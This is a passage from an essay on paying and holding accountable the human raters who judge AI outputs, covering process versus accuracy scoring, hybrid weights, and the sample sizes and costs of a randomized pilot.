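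The project should therefore pay by the hour, without an accuracy bonus, and use a loose form of process accountability. Raters justify a random fifth of their choices. A reviewer checks only whether the reasons are true of the two answers and relevant to the user's request, not whether she would have chosen the same answer. Low grades lead to coaching, and to removal if they continue, but they don't change a rater's pay from week to week. The project also gives raters some pairs twice, with the order of the answers swapped, to help decide whose work to review first.

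The project should also separately check the parts that have right answers. If answer A gives a wrong date, a fact-checker can establish that before the preference rater sees the pair. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people who used LLM tools produced better data than people working alone, particularly on objective tasks. Gold questions still work for preference items if the raters' job is to apply a company policy.

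A critic could argue that this scheme grades raters' explanations, which may not reflect how they made their choices. People can write convincing reasons even for a choice they never made, and raters who learn which reasons pass review may start to choose answers that are easy to defend. The project would then lose the honest disagreement it is paying for.

Keeping grades out of weekly pay weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, because raters still want to keep their jobs. Project staff can check for the problem by giving the same 100 pairs to new raters and to raters who have had months of reviews. If new raters typically split 60 to 40 and experienced raters split 80 to 20, the experienced raters may have learned from their reviews to agree. They might instead have become better at noticing real differences, so staff should read their reasons before changing anything.

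### Judging a long piece of code or research

A rater might have a day to judge a 3,000-line program or a 40-page research report written by an AI. A serious flaw might be discovered six months later or never. The project's managers know some useful steps, such as running the tests or recalculating the main result, but a rater can complete them all and still miss the flaw. The task resembles Ouchi's example of a research laboratory, where results are hard to measure and no known procedure reliably produces good work.

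Few accuracy results will arrive in time to be useful. If a rater judges two pieces a week and one in ten has a serious flaw, she will see about five flawed pieces in half a year. A rater who catches half of all serious flaws has a 19% chance of catching at least four of those five. One who catches 80% has a 26% chance of catching three or fewer. A large bonus based on these results would often go to the wrong person.

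The project should spend its money on choosing and keeping good specialists, and pay them a fixed rate that covers the time a proper review takes. Each specialist submits a short record of what she did and didn't check and how likely she thinks a serious flaw is. The project plants flaws in some of the pieces and follows up on a random sample of the rest. It uses the results to give feedback and decide whom to rehire.

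Breaking the work into parts makes more of it measurable. A project can plant one error in each of several functions and check each separately. But some flaws appear only when the parts work together, such as a mismatch in the units two functions use, so somebody still has to judge the whole.

The record should name the person who will respond if a flaw is found. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a paper on work that people share with AI, argues that institutions should identify the decisions for which a person must explain the reasoning, answer challenges and take responsibility for corrections. It also warns that detailed process records can lead to surveillance and simplistic judgments about effort. A list of what the specialist checked is more useful than a recording of her screen, which mostly shows how active she appeared to be.

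The greatest danger of this scheme is that specialists in a trusted group may all overlook the same flaws because they have similar training. Raters can also keep a good reputation after their work gets worse if there are few results to judge it by. Ouchi's clans depend on stable membership, so the scheme doesn't suit a platform that replaces its raters every few weeks. To find shared blind spots, the project can pay outsiders to plant the flaws and to review some of the approved work again. Nobody has tested this combination on raters of AI outputs, so the case for it rests on Ouchi's theory and on the weakness of the alternatives.

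### How hybrid weights pick the winner

All three recommendations are hybrids to some degree. When a project adds process and accuracy scores together, the weights can decide whether the bonus goes to a rater who follows the procedure well but is often wrong, or to one who is more accurate but keeps poor records.

| | Process score | Accuracy score | Equal weights | 30% process, 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
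| Rater A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 69 |
| Rater B | 60 | 85 | 72.5 | 77.5 |

The two raters get equal scores when process has about 45% of the weight. Rewarding A would be a mistake if the project's goal is accurate labels, but it might not be if the project needs written reasons to train new raters.

The stated weights can also differ from each score's actual influence on the total. If reviewers give everyone between 80 and 90 for process while accuracy runs from 50 to 90, then under equal weights process can change a rater's total by at most 5 points, while accuracy can change it by 20. The project can correct this by rescaling the scores to have the same spread, but if process grades differ mostly because some reviewers are harsher than others, rescaling will magnify those differences.

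Small samples are another problem. With 20 test items each, B's lead of 8.5 points at 30% process has a standard error of about 9.5 points, even if the process scores are exact. With 200 items, the standard error falls to 3 points.

Raters will also look for the easiest way to gain points. Suppose an hour of practice would add either 10 points to a rater's process score, because she learns to write fuller justifications, or 4 points to her accuracy score. Even if process makes up only 30% of her total and accuracy the rest, practising writing adds 3 points to the total and practising accuracy adds 2.8. The weights that favour B over A would still encourage both to practise writing justifications. Patil and colleagues warn that people with competing goals often concentrate on one and neglect the other.

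Patil and colleagues also describe a hybrid from finance that doesn't add scores together. Investment managers must stay within risk limits and earn rewards for their returns within them. A rating project could similarly require a minimum process score and base the whole bonus on accuracy. With a minimum of 50, both raters qualify and B earns more, but raising it to 70 leaves B with no bonus. The minimum should therefore cover only steps that the project has shown to matter, such as quoting a real source.

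### Testing the schemes in a pilot

A manager can use the four questions to narrow the options, but only a trial with the project's own raters can show which scheme works best. She should assign raters to schemes at random, give every group similar items, and keep average pay equal across groups. If the bonus group earns an extra $2 an hour on average, the flat-pay group should get $2 more an hour too. Otherwise, any difference in results could be due to the higher pay rather than the scheme.

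She then needs a measure of accuracy that no scheme rewards directly. The project can hide items whose answers independent experts have verified in everyone's work, and leave those items out of all pay calculations. Raters should know that some items are for research but not which ones. If the project instead measured accuracy with the gold questions that determine the bonus, a group that had only learned to recognise those questions would seem to have improved.

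The hidden items should include persuasive wrong answers, because raters and auditors are most likely to both miss those errors. True and false versions of the same claim, each written in a persuasive and an unpersuasive style, can separate the effect of style on ratings from the effect of truth.

| | Plain | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Phosphorus feeds algae." | "Lake scientists have long known that phosphorus, a key nutrient, speeds the growth of algae." |
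| Wrong | "Phosphorus slows the growth of algae." | "Lake scientists have long known that phosphorus, a key nutrient, slows the growth of algae." |

Each rater should see only one version of a claim. A rater who trusts confident writing will do well on persuasive correct answers and badly on persuasive incorrect ones.

Suppose accuracy is 67% under the present scheme, about the same as for unassisted raters on DeepMind's difficult sentences, and the manager wants to detect an improvement to 72%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs this many ratings:

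(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.67 × 0.33 + 0.72 × 0.28) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,330

This assumes that every rating is independent, but ratings by the same person tend to be right or wrong together. If each rater judges 28 hidden items and the correlation between results from the same rater is 0.05, the project has to multiply the number of ratings by 1 + (27 × 0.05), or 2.35. Each group then needs about 3,100 ratings, or 112 raters. The correlation of 0.05 is a guess that the project should check against its own records. At 0.10, each group would need about 4,900 ratings.

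Using more raters for fewer items each requires fewer ratings in total. With 14 hidden items per rater, about 2,200 ratings are enough, but they have to come from 157 people. The project can calculate each rater's accuracy and compare the group averages, which avoids treating one person's 28 ratings as 28 independent results. It should include people who quit partway through, since a scheme that drives out weak or annoyed raters can otherwise look better than it is.

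Expecting an improvement of five points may be optimistic. In pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions with a chatbot's help, a bonus of 10 cents per right answer came with an increase of only three points. Even that increase may not have come from the bonus, because the two conditions were run as separate pilots. To detect an improvement from 67% to 70%, each group would need about 8,800 ratings from 316 raters.

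A pilot with three groups also needs more raters in each group. If the manager wants to compare every pair of groups without raising the risk of a false positive, each group needs about 149 raters to detect the five-point difference. She may do better to test only the two most promising schemes.

If hidden items make up a tenth of the work, each rater has to complete 280 ratings, which takes about 11 hours. Paying 112 raters $15 an hour costs about $19,000 per group, but nine-tenths of that pays for ratings the project needed anyway. With seven hidden items of each type, a pilot of this size could also detect an improvement from 50% to 60% on the persuasive wrong answers alone, under the same assumptions.

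The manager should decide beforehand how much an improvement is worth. If a scheme adds nine cents to the cost of each rating and raises accuracy by five points, each additional correct rating costs $1.80. By comparison, Jain and colleagues raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% by taking the majority verdict of an average of 5.5 raters per sentence. At 60 cents a rating, the extra raters cost about $49 for each additional correct verdict. A cheap scheme would therefore be good value even if it raised accuracy only modestly.

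Eleven hours is too short a time to see how people adapt. In the tournament, outcome accountability gained most of its advantage later in the season, and raters need time to learn what a reviewer likes or which items are gold. The project should keep the random groups for several months and test them again with new hidden items.
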